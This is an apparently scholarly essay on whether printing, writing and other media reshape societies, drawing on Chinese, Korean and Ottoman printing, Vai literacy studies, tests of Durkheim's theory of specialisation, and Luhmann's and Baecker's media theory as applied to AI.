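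Printing did change things in China. Under the Song, men entered the civil service through examinations on the classics, and printed texts may have helped candidates from families without recent officials to compete. Anyone who looks only for a Reformation or an industrial revolution would miss this kind of change.

### Korean metal type

The Korean state developed metal type in the thirteenth century, some two hundred years before Gutenberg, and shortages seem to have prompted it. In 1127 a struggle for the throne destroyed part of Korea's royal book collection, and China's Song government fled south and nearly stopped supplying books. Korea had little of the wood that Chinese carvers preferred, but it had plenty of metal and skilled founders. Hippe takes this as a sign that people may invent a technique because they lack the materials for an older one.

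In 1443 King Sejong gave Korea an alphabet. He wanted uneducated people to be able to follow legal proceedings, which officials recorded in Chinese characters. Members of the elite objected that commoners who could read easily might criticise the administration. They also feared that the alphabet would undermine the long study of the Chinese classics, on which their own position depended. A later king temporarily banned the alphabet after someone used it to criticise him. Chinese characters remained the main script of government and scholarship for more than four centuries after 1443.

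So Korea had both of the things usually credited for Gutenberg's success, yet no comparable upheaval followed. One explanation is again the cost of type. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and a printer who cast type by the block needed about 2,350 different pieces, which was much more expensive than type for the Roman alphabet. But Korean printers could also use woodblocks, which supported a commercial book trade in China, where the script had even more characters.

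Government policy probably mattered more. The Chosŏn dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910, kept metal type under royal control and suppressed unofficial printing that used it. Its Neo-Confucian officials valued books for moral instruction and disapproved of selling them for profit. Gutenberg, by contrast, was a businessman looking for customers. A smaller market in Korea may also have discouraged commercial printing, but this is hard to judge because the royal monopoly prevented anyone from testing how many buyers there were.

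### Arabic script in the Ottoman Empire

Printing reached the Ottoman Empire within a few decades of Gutenberg, when Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493. Armenians followed in the 1560s. But nobody in the city officially printed Ottoman Turkish, which was then written in Arabic characters, until İbrahim Müteferrika published his first book in 1729. Printers in Italy and Paris had printed Arabic characters long before, so the script was not an insuperable obstacle. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) gives these figures for what followed.

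| Period | Books | Printers |
|---|---|---|
| 1729–1743 | 17 | Müteferrika's press |
| 1745–1800 | 16 | Occasional restarts of the trade |
| Decade from 1831 | 278 | Six new presses |
| Following decade | 394 | Thirteen new presses |

Historians long attributed the delay in Ottoman printing to a ban supposedly issued by Sultan Bayezid II in 1485 and renewed by his son Selim I in 1515 on pain of death. In 1911 the historian Mystakidis reported that the decree existed. Five years later Efdaleddin Bey objected that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so Mystakidis could not have seen it there, and nobody has found it since. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to early modern European writers. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. Schwartz argues that Europe's experience of print has had too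 much influence on the study of Ottoman printing. Historians who ask why the Ottomans did not print often assume that print would have transformed their society, which is what a comparison should test.

Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decree is doubtful but think that some severe restriction on printing existed. Müteferrika asked for explicit permission to print, and the edict that granted it promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". They attribute the restriction to the sultans' need for legitimacy, meaning the public's acceptance of their right to rule and to tax. Religious scholars supplied much of this legitimacy through sermons and legal opinions. The scholars' influence depended on oral teaching, in which a student read a text aloud to a master who certified that he had understood it. Cheap books would have weakened that influence by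 letting people learn without the scholars.

The three economists put this into a formula for the ruler's revenue:

revenue = β₀ × S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

S₀ is what society produces without the new technology, and β₀ is the share of it that the ruler can collect. θ measures how productively people may use the technology, from 1 (no use) up to some maximum. γ is negative if wider use weakens the ruler's legitimacy, so that he collects a smaller share of a larger total. His revenue peaks where θ equals −1/γ. Suppose free use would triple production, so the maximum θ is 3. If γ is −0.2, the peak is at 5, above that maximum, and the ruler allows every use. If γ is −0.5, the peak is at 2, and he permits some uses and forbids others. If γ is −1.5, the peak is below 1, and he bans the technology.

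On this account, European rulers had a γ close to zero. They had relied less on the Church since the late thirteenth century, and universities had already ended the monasteries' control of book production. Suppression was also difficult because printers could move to rival states. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press by only twenty years. In the Ottoman Empire, religious scholars lost standing during the seventeenth century as a few families took over the highest religious offices, while provincial notables became more useful to the sultan. The sultan permitted printing in the 1720s, after these changes.

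But nobody has measured γ, and inferring it from a ruler's decision would let the theory explain any decision afterwards. The best independent support for the theory is the Ottomans' quick adoption of firearms. They learned of firearms in the 1380s and had armed soldiers with them within a few decades, as the theory predicts for a technology that strengthens a ruler's hold on power. This also counts against the old idea that Ottoman rulers simply disliked novelty.

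Low demand is the main rival explanation. Historians estimate that Ottoman literacy was still about 2–3% in 1800, compared with 10–30% in Western Europe in the sixteenth century, and wages were lower in Istanbul than in north-western Europe. Müteferrika's small output is consistent with low demand, and Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* describes Müteferrika's venture as an accident in surroundings that were not ready for it. But Müteferrika's licence excluded religious books, which were the most likely to sell, so restriction could also explain his small output. The government lifted that exclusion in 1802. Only 60 of the 278 new books in the decade after 1831 were religious, which suggests that the growth in printing came more from the schoolbooks and administrative works that the state now wanted.

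Restrictions on printing and low demand for printed works may also have reinforced each other, since people have less reason to learn to read where few such works are for sale. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* attributes part of the long-run effect of Ottoman rule in Central and Eastern Europe to the late arrival of presses, and concludes that the press was necessary but not sufficient for mass literacy. In Cairo, the first Ottoman city with a lasting print culture, government printing began in the 1820s and private presses printed for profit from the 1850s. Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums* shows that both operated alongside a long-established manuscript industry.

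### Does writing change how people think?

Scholars have made even larger claims for writing than for print. In 1963 the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued in *The Consequences of Literacy* that literacy changes both thought and institutions. They held that people without writing adjust their memory of the past to fit the present without noticing. One of their examples was the state of Gonja, in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, officials wrote down a story in which the state's founder had seven sons, one for each of its divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and the founder in the story had five sons.

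Goody and Watt thought that readers who could compare old written accounts with new ones, and see what had changed, became more sceptical, separated history from myth, and developed formal logic. They gave special importance to the Greek alphabet because it was easy enough for many citizens to learn, whereas more complex scripts, such as Chinese, tended to restrict reading to an elite. They also linked widespread reading to the democracy of the Greek cities.

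The claim that literacy itself changes how people think is hard to test because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn to answer strangers' questions, sort things into categories and explain their reasoning. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria found that Central Asian villagers with a little education sorted objects and reasoned differently from those with none. Schooling, literacy and collective farming had reached them at about the same time, so his results could not separate the effects of the three.

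Scribner and Cole explain in *Literacy without Schooling* that they could study the effects of literacy apart from those of school among the Vai people of Liberia. The Vai had invented a script in the nineteenth century in which each character stands for a syllable, and people learned it from relatives and friends. Some Vai read Arabic, which they learned by reciting the Qur'an with a religious teacher. Others read English, which they learned in Western-style schools, and many could not read.

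The two psychologists and their colleagues surveyed more than six hundred adults, ran further experiments, and reported the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, by the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, describes how they combined psychological testing with anthropological fieldwork. They gave people standard tests of sorting, memory, logic and knowledge about language. They also observed how people used each script and designed tasks that tested the skills those uses required.

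| Script | How people learned it | Where its readers did better |
|---|---|---|
| Vai | From relatives and friends, to write letters and keep records | Discussing grammar, joining syllables into words, giving clear instructions |
| Arabic | From a religious teacher, by reciting the Qur'an | Recalling a list that grew by one word at a time |
| English | At school | Logic problems, and above all explaining their answers |

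Literacy by itself had no general effect on thinking. In logic, people who had learned to read outside school gained no overall advantage from it, so literacy did not substitute for schooling (Spinuzzi, 2018). Schooling accounted for most of the differences on the standard tests, particularly in how people justified their answers, but not all of them. On the sorting tests, which Luria had used, only living in a town was consistently associated with grouping things by category. The advantages of Vai and Arabic readers were narrow and matched what they practised, such as making themselves clear to an absent reader in letters or memorising scripture a little at a time.

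This is strong evidence against the view that learning to read transforms an individual's mind. It is much weaker evidence against Goody and Watt's claims about how institutions change when a society accumulates records over generations and people argue over them. Vai readers wrote mainly letters and personal records, so they had little written tradition to criticise. Goody later joined Scribner and Cole to study the papers of Ansumana Sonie, a Vai man who used the script to keep the membership lists and rules of a local association. Such records can change how a group runs its affairs even if its members score no higher on a logic test.

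### Conditions to look for in a new case

These societies differ in too many ways for anyone to prove that any one condition was necessary. But each place where an expected effect was weak or late lacked something that places with a strong effect had. The table turns these differences into checks a forecaster can apply to another knowledge technology.

| Condition | Evidence for it | What to check |
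|---|---|---|
| The technique is far cheaper than the existing one | European presses competed with scribes; Chinese printers already had inexpensive woodblocks when movable type appeared | The cost of the same task before and after |
| Many people can use it and afford it | Few Ottoman subjects could read | The share of adults who can use it unaided, and its price in hours of work |
| No single authority controls supply | Korean kings held the metal type; European printers could move to another town | The number of independent suppliers, and whether one government could stop them all |
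| Suppliers profit by finding new users | Korean officials disapproved of selling books; competition among European printers went with more Protestant printing | Who pays the suppliers, and for what |
| Rulers do not depend on the groups it weakens | Ottoman sultans relied on religious scholars | Which organisations owe their authority to control of this knowledge, and whether the government needs their support |
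| People practise the new use regularly | Vai readers improved at what they used their script for | Whether schools, firms or courts have made the use routine, and how their members compare with other users |

The condition about rulers has the weakest support, because historians still dispute whether the Ottoman state banned printing. The evidence is strongest for the condition about practice, since Scribner and Cole compared people within one society who knew different scripts. But their study concerns individual skills, so extending its findings to institutions requires separate evidence.

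A society can meet several of these conditions and still not develop as Europe did. China, for example, had inexpensive printing and commercial publishers for centuries. The list is therefore more useful for finding reasons to doubt a forecast than for confirming one. Forecasters also need to complete it before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can always explain away a failed prediction by adding another missing condition, as historians could for any country that had the press but no Reformation.

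## Was Durkheim right about how societies become specialised?

The comparisons with China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire identify conditions but don't explain how a change in communication reorganises a whole society. Émile Durkheim offered an explanation in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), with better communication as one of the causes. He argued that growing contact between people pushes them to specialise, and that societies therefore move from cohesion based on likeness to cohesion based on mutual dependence. Later research has weakened his account of the direction in which societies change much more than his account of why people specialise.

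### How contact leads to specialisation

Durkheim began with societies made up of similar groups, such as clans or villages, in which most people do the same work and the groups have little contact with each other. Such a society changes when its population grows, which he called an increase in volume, and when its members come into closer contact, which he called an increase in density. Oregon State University's *Division of Labor, Book 2*, a set of extracts in modern English, lists what he thought raises density. People who once lived far apart settle closer together, cities form and grow by drawing in migrants, and easier, faster communication and transport narrow the gaps between groups.

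Contact leads to specialisation through competition. Suppose three valleys each have one shoemaker, who makes every kind of shoe. Once a good road joins the valleys, customers can compare the three shoemakers, and the least skilled begins to lose trade. If he turns to making saddles, he stops competing with the other two and may start selling to them. Durkheim took this reasoning from Charles Darwin, who had observed that creatures compete most fiercely when they need the same things. Durkheim applied this to occupations, remarking that a town's shoemaker does not compete with its hatter.

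But Durkheim thought specialisation was only one possible response to competition, since the losing shoemaker could also emigrate or accept a poorer living. He also thought rivals would divide the work between them only if they already belonged to the same society, because competition between complete strangers would drive them further apart.

In Durkheim's account, a knowledge technology matters because it brings more people, and therefore their work, into contact, which corresponds to what Eisenstein called dissemination. Typographical fixity plays no part in his mechanism, so a technique that preserved texts perfectly but connected nobody would not change the division of labour. Roads and railways fit the mechanism at least as well as books do.

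Just before the chapter *Secondary Factors* in the same book, Durkheim also admits that people can live close together, or own the latest equipment, without dealing with one another much. A society may copy another's economy but keep its own older structure. He thought such cases exceptional.

Where contact did increase, he thought the result was forced on people. In a passage reproduced in University of Minnesota Duluth's *Sociological Theory*, he calls civilisation "the necessary consequence" of changes in volume and density, and says people develop science, art and industry because they could not otherwise live in the new conditions. George Simpson, who translated the book into English in 1933, warned that by the *progrès* of the division of labour Durkheim meant its advances, not moral improvement.

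### Solidarity and its visible sign

Durkheim then asked what holds people together once their work and beliefs differ. He argued that a society of similar people is held together by their likeness, and he called this bond mechanical solidarity. Its members share a collective conscience, which he defined as the "totality of beliefs and sentiments common to average citizens of the same society" (quoted in Cotterrell, 1977, *Durkheim on Legal Development and Social Solidarity*). As specialisation advances, this conscience grows weaker and vaguer, until the main thing people still firmly share is respect for the dignity of the individual. They are then held together mainly by needing one another, as the organs of a body do, so Durkheim called this bond organic solidarity.

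Nobody can observe solidarity directly, so Durkheim used law as an outward sign that varied with it. Repressive law makes an offender suffer, by taking his property, honour, freedom or life, because he has offended beliefs that everyone holds. Restitutive law only puts things back as they were. When a builder breaks a contract, a court makes him pay for the loss, but the neighbours feel no outrage and few of them could explain the rule he broke. Durkheim counted contract, commercial, family and administrative law as restitutive, except for any penal rules they contain. He expected restitutive law to become the larger part of the law as the division of labour grew.

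Durkheim devoted the last part of the book to abnormal forms of specialisation, which did not produce solidarity. The most important was anomie, a lack of rules governing relations between specialists. His examples were commercial crises, conflict between employers and workers, and the splitting of science into disciplines that ignored one another. He thought industry had changed too fast for opposing interests to have reached a balance yet. He expected rules to develop once specialists had dealt with one another closely and for long enough.

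Durkheim described other failures too. In the forced division of labour, class or inherited wealth puts people into work that does not suit their abilities. That is why he compares the modern need for justice with the ancient need for a common faith, in the line that heads Oregon State University's *Division of Labor, Book 3*. In another kind of failure, poor coordination leaves each worker with too little to do. To supply missing rules, Durkheim proposed elected councils for each industry, something like the old craft guilds, with power over wages and working conditions. Cotterrell explains that he did so because the state was too remote from each trade to write rules that fitted it. Durkheim treated specialisation as a necessity, but he thought that people had to build some of the institutions that would make it bearable.

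The abnormal forms also make Durkheim's theory harder to refute. If specialisation with cohesion supports the theory, and specialisation without cohesion counts as abnormal, almost no result would count against it. The theory is testable only if an observer can recognise the abnormal case in advance, for instance by finding that specialists in a new industry have no settled rules and rarely deal with each other.

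### Tests on 51 societies

Durkheim's claim that repressive law dominates simple societies and restitutive law complex ones drew early criticism. Spitzer's *Punishment and Social Organization* (1975) lists Robert Merton's *Durkheim's Division of Labor in Society* among the works that reject it. Merton's paper first appeared in 1934, a year after the English translation of Durkheim's book. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had already described, in 1926, how important restitution was in a society with little specialisation.

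Thirty years after Merton, Richard Schwartz and James Miller published a study of 51 societies, ranging from the Siriono and the Copper Eskimo to imperial Rome and Elizabethan England. They recorded whether each had mediation (regular help from people outside the family in settling disputes), police (an armed force that spent at least part of its time enforcing rules) and counsel (specialised advocates who were not relatives). Societies with counsel also had police and mediation, and almost every society with police had mediation, but many had mediation alone.

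Schwartz and Miller found nearly the reverse of Durkheim's pattern, if mediation stands for restitutive law and police for repressive law. Eighteen of the twenty societies with police had substantial specialisation, as well as money and full-time officials. Many societies with mediation had no specialists.

Baxi (1974), in *Durkheim and Legal Evolution*, replied that the result depended on how police were defined. A specialised police force is a product of the division of labour, so simple societies were bound to seem short of repressive law, even though a community can punish offenders without such a force. He also pointed out that Durkheim's claim was about proportions. Durkheim gave restitutive law "a very minor position" in simple societies but never said that they lacked it, so finding some mediation there does not contradict him.

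In his reply, *Legal Evolution and the Durkheim Hypothesis*, Schwartz (1974) agreed that he and Miller had not designed their study to test Durkheim and could not have disproved him. He partly blamed Durkheim, who in places described restitutive law as the work of magistrates and lawyers. If restitutive law requires such specialists, simple societies lack it by definition, and evidence from them cannot test his claim. But Schwartz accepted the objection to using police as a measure. He replaced it with punishment, which he counted as present if a public authority punished crimes against people or property instead of leaving revenge to the victim, the family or the gods. He then checked which societies had full-time priests, teachers or officials. This information was available for 45 of the 51.

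| Legal institutions | Societies | With at least one kind of full-time specialist |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 11 | 1 |
| Mediation only | 10 | 2 |
| Mediation and punishment | 9 | 5 |
| Mediation, punishment and police | 11 | 10 |
| All of these and counsel | 4 | 4 |

Two of the 51 societies did not quite fit this order, and Schwartz placed them where they fitted best. Specialists existed in 19 of the 24 societies with official punishment, compared with 3 of the 21 without it. Societies could have mediation without specialists. Schwartz concluded that the findings were still contrary to Durkheim's.

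The new measure addresses Baxi's complaint about police but not his point about proportions. Schwartz recorded whether a society had mediation and punishment, but not how many disputes ended in compensation and how many in a penalty. His figures show that people can settle disputes by mediation without a division of labour, but not which kind of law made up the larger share. Durkheim also argued that specialisation changes solidarity, which in turn changes law, and Schwartz could measure only specialisation and law. A mismatch between those two might mean that specialisation does not change solidarity, or only that law is a poor indicator of solidarity.

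### Does punishment become milder?

Spitzer tested a claim that is easier to check. In "Two Laws of Penal Evolution" (1899–1900), Durkheim argued that punishment becomes less severe as societies develop, except under absolute rulers, and that imprisonment gradually replaces other penalties.

Spitzer took 48 societies from a large collection of anthropological records. He chose 13 of them at random within regions to replace societies with poor data. He and a colleague separately sorted the 48 into four groups by the harshness of their punishments, and disagreed on 6% of cases. The harshest group used torture, mutilation and severe beatings for a wide range of offences. The mildest relied on fines, compensation or confinement. He had complexity ratings for 30 of the societies, and for 37 he knew whether people lived in compact, fairly permanent settlements or were more dispersed.

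| Societies | Number | In the harshest group | In the mildest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 17 | 2 (12%) | 7 (41%) |
| Complex | 13 | 6 (46%) | 4 (31%) |
| Dispersed | 21 | 3 (14%) | 7 (33%) |
| Concentrated | 16 | 9 (56%) | 3 (19%) |

The numbers are small, but the results for both complexity and concentration are the opposite of what Durkheim's law predicts. His exception for absolute rulers could explain this, since every society in the harshest group but one had a powerful ruler or elite. But the exception requires absolute power to arise by historical accident, unconnected with how developed a society is. Spitzer found that 14 of the 16 concentrated societies had organised states, compared with 8 of the 21 dispersed ones, so Durkheim could not treat strong government as an accident.

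The evidence supported one of Durkheim's ideas, that people punish most harshly when a crime offends something they hold sacred or in common. In the harshest group, 10 of 14 societies gave major penalties for at least three kinds of crime against religion, morals or the state, compared with 4 of 14 in the mildest group. The Navaho and the Thonga usually settled offences by compensation but punished witchcraft with death. Such collective crimes were more common in the complex societies, although Durkheim had expected them to decline with development.

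Spitzer suggested that the severity of punishment may rise and then fall as societies develop. Small egalitarian societies punish mildly, early states punish harshly because they have to force obedience on groups that used to govern themselves, and established market societies punish more mildly again. In his view, Durkheim saw a steady decline because he left out the simplest societies and treated ancient Egypt, Rome and the absolute monarchies of Europe as exceptions. Spitzer's data provide evidence mainly about the rise, since almost all of his 48 societies were non-industrial.

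### What Durkheim's defenders answer

Cotterrell says he is not mainly trying to defend Durkheim, but he thinks the tests measured the wrong things. Durkheim was much more interested in the content of a society's rules than in how people settle quarrels or enforce decisions. Two neighbours may accept a mediator because it is convenient, even if their society has no body of restitutive law. A crowd that stones an offender is applying penal law if a tribunal, which could be the whole people, has judged him under established rules. Cotterrell therefore doubts that Schwartz's measure of punishment through government solves the problem.

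He finds some support for Durkheim in an earlier study by Schwartz of two Israeli farming settlements of about 500 people each. In one, members shared property, and collective opinion enforced strict norms. In the other, families owned property and ran their own farms, and they needed detailed rules to settle property questions. Those rules were restitutive in Durkheim's sense, while the informal controls in the communal settlement seem to have been mainly repressive. This fits Durkheim's prediction, but neither settlement was turning into the other, so the comparison isn't evidence of how societies develop over time.

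Cotterrell suggests that a fair test may have to use only societies with written laws, because Durkheim drew most of his evidence from written codes. This would protect the theory, but it would leave Durkheim's starting point untested, because societies without writing ought to be the clearest cases of mechanical solidarity. It would also prevent anyone from using the theory to study the effects of writing, since every society in the test would already have it.

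Schwartz and Spitzer both used a scale of complexity that Linton Freeman and Robert Winch published in 1957. On that scale, societies tend to acquire money, official punishment, full-time priests, teachers and officials, and finally a written language. The Ashanti, Creek, Hopi, Navaho and Venda rank just below the last step, with all three kinds of specialist but no written language. These specialists evidently did not depend on writing, and the order fits the idea that specialisation creates a need for records at least as well as the idea that writing leads to specialisation.

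### Can specialisation run backwards?

In *Big Structures, Large Processes, Huge Comparisons* (1984), the sociologist Charles Tilly denied that specialisation is the general direction of social change. According to Castañeda's *Charles Tilly* (2009), Durkheim was Tilly's main target among the nineteenth-century theorists.

Tilly traced the theory to the worries of ordinary Europeans. After the revolutions of 1848, the King of Bavaria held an essay contest on how to relieve poverty, and more than six hundred people entered. A master stocking knitter blamed machines for ruining households, and a police official feared that the growing number of poor people would soon demand a share of the property of the rich. Tilly saw a common assumption in such complaints, that growth and specialisation pull a society apart, shared belief and respect for authority hold it together, and disorder follows when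 the first process outpaces the second. He thought that social scientists, including Durkheim, had turned this folk wisdom into theory. That origin does not make the theory false, and Tilly's historical evidence matters more.

Tilly's best example of societies becoming less differentiated is the industrialisation of nineteenth-century Europe, even though it looks like the strongest case for growing specialisation. For centuries much manufacturing had taken place in the countryside, where households combined farming with weaving, seasonal migration and domestic service. Small producers, linked by merchants, made a great variety of goods. Then capital became concentrated in large urban firms, many of which succeeded by making a few cheap, standardised products, and these firms drove the small producers out of business. Industrial villages lost people and trade and became almost purely agricultural.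 Anyone who studies only the new factories sees tasks being subdivided but misses the places where work became less varied. Tilly also cites the merging of small territories into national states and the growth of mass consumption.

Durkheim's mechanism can explain some of this. If density makes people specialise, a countryside that loses its people and its trade should specialise less. But the railways that joined villages to cities also increased contact, and the resulting competition led many villagers to give up their trade or leave. Durkheim had mentioned these outcomes but largely set them aside. The rural evidence is therefore compatible with a tendency to specialise that depends on circumstances, but not with one that moves a whole society in a single direction.

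Tilly also attacked the belief that rapid change breeds disorder, which resembles Durkheim's idea of anomie. In the twentieth century many scholars expected people who moved to the fast-growing cities of Africa, Asia and Latin America to become isolated and unruly. Joan Nelson reviewed the evidence in 1979 and found that most did not, because relatives and people from the same home area helped them settle. Tilly concedes that scholars have not settled the wider dispute over the causes of conflict, in which he had taken a side. Durkheim's anomie concerns missing rules between specialists, so Nelson's findings weaken a broader version of the idea more than his own.

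Sewell (1990), in *Three Temporalities*, makes a different objection, to histories that explain events by the state towards which society is supposedly moving. Such histories neglect what people did and the particular conditions they faced. He counts Durkheim's movement from mechanical to organic solidarity among the examples. Historians who call one protest movement backward-looking and another forward-looking make the same mistake, because they use knowledge of who won later as if it explained what happened at the time. Sewell instead treats history as a chain of events, many of which could have gone otherwise, partly because people can examine the arrangements they live under and change them.

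He finds the same fault in Tilly's first book, on the revolt of 1793 in the Vendée, in western France. Tilly compared two neighbouring districts, one that supported the French Revolution and one that rose against it, as if they were at earlier and later stages of urbanisation. But the differences between their villages and fields went back to the early Middle Ages, so the rebellious district was not on its way to becoming like the other.

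This objection also limits the tests of Durkheim. Schwartz and Spitzer compared societies that anthropologists and historians had observed at different times and places, then treated the differences as steps that one society might pass through, although the Navaho, for example, were not an early version of imperial Rome. Their findings count against Durkheim's claim about which features occur together, but they don't establish a rival sequence from mediation to police, or from mild punishment to harsh.

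### What a forecaster can keep

Durkheim's explanation of specialisation does not depend on the sequence of social development he proposed. A forecaster can still use it as a conditional claim that when a technology brings many more people's work into competition, some of them will specialise, provided that they share enough rules to trade with one another and that leaving, giving up or selling out to a larger firm is not easier. Unlike the claim that societies advance towards organic solidarity, this claim can prove wrong in a particular place, and a forecaster can say beforehand what would show that. No study described here tested it directly. Schwartz and Spitzer examined law and punishment, and Dittmar's figures on printing measured the size of cities, not the variety of trades in them.

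To use Durkheim's theory, a forecaster would need to know whether the technology increases contact between competing producers, and then count occupations before and after its arrival, both in places that lost work and in places that gained it. For AI, even the first step is uncertain. A language model might expose a translator to competitors everywhere, which would favour specialisation, or it might let her clients do without a translator, which would not. Niklas Luhmann's later theory, in which society divides into spheres such as law and science, gives communication a larger role than Durkheim did. A forecaster would also have to ask whether that theory describes a tendency under stated conditions or an end state that societies are bound to reach.

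## Does each new medium bring a new form of society?

Several theorists have described history as a series in which a new form of society follows each new way of communicating. If the series is sound, a forecaster can treat AI as its next step. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) developed the fullest version. He studied social differentiation, the division of a society into parts, which may be similar groups, ranked strata or specialised spheres such as law and science. This is a broader subject than the division of work, which Durkheim studied.

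### More communication than a society can handle

Luhmann held that a society consists of communications rather than people. Someone says something, someone else understands it as a message, and the exchange continues only if a further message accepts or rejects it. Every society has customs that settle which messages people take up. A new medium lets people produce far more messages than they can sort using those customs.

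The sociologist Dirk Baecker, who trained under Luhmann, calls this surplus an overflow of meaning. In *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, he argues that societies first have to find ways to reject most of what a new medium makes possible, and then slowly accept some of it. Each medium in his series therefore has its own surplus, a structure that develops to handle it, and a guiding idea that limits it.

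| Medium | What there is too much of | Structure | Guiding idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Talk about things that are absent | Tribes | Boundaries on who talks to whom, when and about what |
| Writing | Symbols that reach far into the past and future | Social strata | Purpose, which separates the perfect from the corrupt |
| Printing | Criticism of anything and anybody, by anybody | Functional systems, such as markets and science | Balance, under the rule of reason |
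| Computers | Control | Networks | Possibly "system" |

The structures differ in how they assign people their places. In a tribal society the parts are alike, and people are born into positions that no achievement can change. Such societies are hard to destroy because a few surviving families or villages can start again after a war or famine. In a society of strata the parts are unequal, and people are born into their rank. Nobles treat one another as equals and everyone else as inferior. In a society of functional systems, the economy, law, politics and science each do one job for everybody, and in principle anyone may buy, sue, vote or study.

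Luhmann also described a fourth form, in which a centre dominates a periphery, as when nobles live in a city and the villages around it keep their tribal organisation. No medium corresponds to this form. Tække (2022) points out in *Algorithmic Differentiation of Society* that Luhmann gave no theoretical reason why there should be exactly four forms and did not rule out others. In Luhmann's account, one form replaces another as the dominant one, and older forms survive inside newer ones, as hierarchy does inside companies. Because he did not think that societies divide ever more finely, part of Tilly's objection to theories of steadily growing specialisation does not apply to him.

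Luhmann also rejected technological determinism, the view that a technology's own properties determine its social effects. He held that a medium sets off changes but doesn't fix their course. In practice, as Tække observes, he often showed only that a social development came after a medium.

### From ranks to functional systems

The change from a society ordered by rank to one divided into functional systems is the best documented transition in the series, and the most relevant to comparing AI with printing. In Luhmann's account, a hierarchy of ranks held the older European society together, so each sphere of life could go without a single standard or authority. Scholars accepted religious, philosophical and rhetorical kinds of truth side by side. Merchants used one currency at the local market and another for distant trade. Empires, churches, cities and territorial states all exercised power,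 often over the same people.

As these activities grew, the inconsistencies became harder to manage. Each sphere responded by organizing itself and no longer coordinating with the others. The economy began to tie every transaction to payment, so access to scarce goods depended on money instead of rank. Europeans kept describing their society as a hierarchy until well into the eighteenth century. Luhmann thought this fiction helped the new order mature by hiding the change as it happened.

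The pressure came from printing, which let people compare texts, after the alphabet had let them sort things into categories. "The printing press evokes critique", Luhmann wrote in *Globalization or World Society?*. His example was the poet Alexander Pope, who assured his readers that some people must be richer and wiser than the rest but are not happier for it. Luhmann remarked that someone who reads this argument in print may come to a different opinion.

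Functional systems could absorb such criticism. An opposition can attack a government, a buyer can refuse a price, and a scientist can dispute a finding without bringing the system down. Baecker describes the result as a set of restless balances. The drawback is that political agreements, prices and laws are always provisional, and nobody coordinates the systems with one another. Luhmann thought this made modern society poor at dealing with damage to its natural environment.

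Eisenstein explained how scholars came to compare books, and Luhmann suggests why the habit of comparison might reorganise politics and trade as well. His account also helps explain a delay of some two centuries or more. But a delay that long leaves room for many other causes, and the dates and places fit the account badly. Luhmann traced the beginnings of functional differentiation to the late Middle Ages, and thought that writing was enough to start the process but printing was necessary to complete it. China had printing for about a thousand years, yet Tække accepts that its society never became fully differentiated by function. On this evidence, printing did not start the change in Europe and was not enough to bring it about in China.

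*Media Revolutions and other Revolutions* (2017) argues that social change comes before a new medium. In its account, farming changes first, then towns and manufacture, and only then is there enough demand for record-keeping and copying to make a new medium worthwhile. Writing appeared in some early cities, though not all, and never among hunter-gatherers, who had nothing to organise that needed it. Where a people went back to hunting and gathering, literacy almost certainly disappeared within about two generations.

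Printing fits the same order less neatly. The fourteenth-century plague left its survivors with the best soils and plenty of game, so food per person peaked. Towns grew despite the smaller population, universities multiplied, and both needed more copies of manuscripts and forms than scribes could supply. Gutenberg then offered his technique to an existing market. The essay adds that the printing revolution also depended on public postal services, since printed sheets reach few people without a way to send them.

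Media may still have effects of their own. Dittmar's and Rubin's comparisons of cities with and without presses are evidence that they do, and the essay grants that a medium can gain momentum once it is established. But the essay weakens the idea that media *begin* new epochs. If towns, universities and trade were already changing, those changes may have produced both the press and much of what Luhmann attributed to it.

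### Networks or algorithms?

Baecker borrowed the phrase "next society" from the management writer Peter Drucker to describe what follows modern society. He started from Luhmann's 1997 suggestion that computers might come to take part in communication. Earlier societies had counted spirits, gods, animals and plants among their partners in conversation, while modern society admitted only human beings. The next society would also include machines.

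Baecker (2007) explains in *Communication with Computers* that the computer causes trouble for existing institutions because it separates the person who enters data from the person who retrieves them. Neither can see the calculation that takes place in between. Luhmann had remarked that people who enter data don't know what others will get out of the computer, and wouldn't need it if they did. A reader can hold a book's author responsible, but the user of a computed answer often can't tell whose intentions, if anyone's, lie behind it.

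Baecker also set out what a machine would need to count as a partner. It must choose each message from among other possible messages and revise its expectations from experience. Its messages must refer to earlier ones and invite later ones. Participants must also be aware of one another. One observable sign of this is that when one participant points out an error, the other corrects it. Finally, what a participant says must affect that participant too. Today's chatbots pass the error test, at least on the surface, since they revise an answer when a user objects to it. It is much harder to establish whether anything they say affects them.

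By 2019 Baecker had concluded that the condition was met. Machines are now taking part in communication for the first time, according to the summary of his lecture *Digitalisation and the next society* (2019). Others who use the same theory are less sure. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, conclude that large language models are neither mere tools nor genuine thinkers, and that they reflect patterns of language that society has already shaped. The paper also cites Watson and Romic, who classify ChatGPT as a self-maintaining part of a separate system of technology.

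Luhmann and Baecker deserve some credit for raising the possibility of machines as partners in conversation long before the public had chatbots. But that was a forecast about technology, and the arrival of chatbots is not evidence for Baecker's forecast about social organisation, that networks will take over from functional systems.

The Danish media researcher Jesper Tække argues that a network cannot be the basic form of a society, because it depends on some other form to exist. He draws on Luhmann, who described networks as chains of favours and useful friendships that survive from older societies and depend on the positions that organisations provide. Tække's example is Facebook, where people form networks but the company Meta governs them through algorithms.

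Tække therefore proposes "algorithmic differentiation". In every functional system, software now helps to process applications, such as those for loans, insurance, rented homes and hospital treatment. Tribal societies fixed each person to one position, and stratified societies fixed each person to one rank. Functional systems released people from both, although people still needed money, education and often citizenship to take part. Tække expects that, under algorithmic differentiation, software will use data about each individual to admit them to or exclude them from one process after another.

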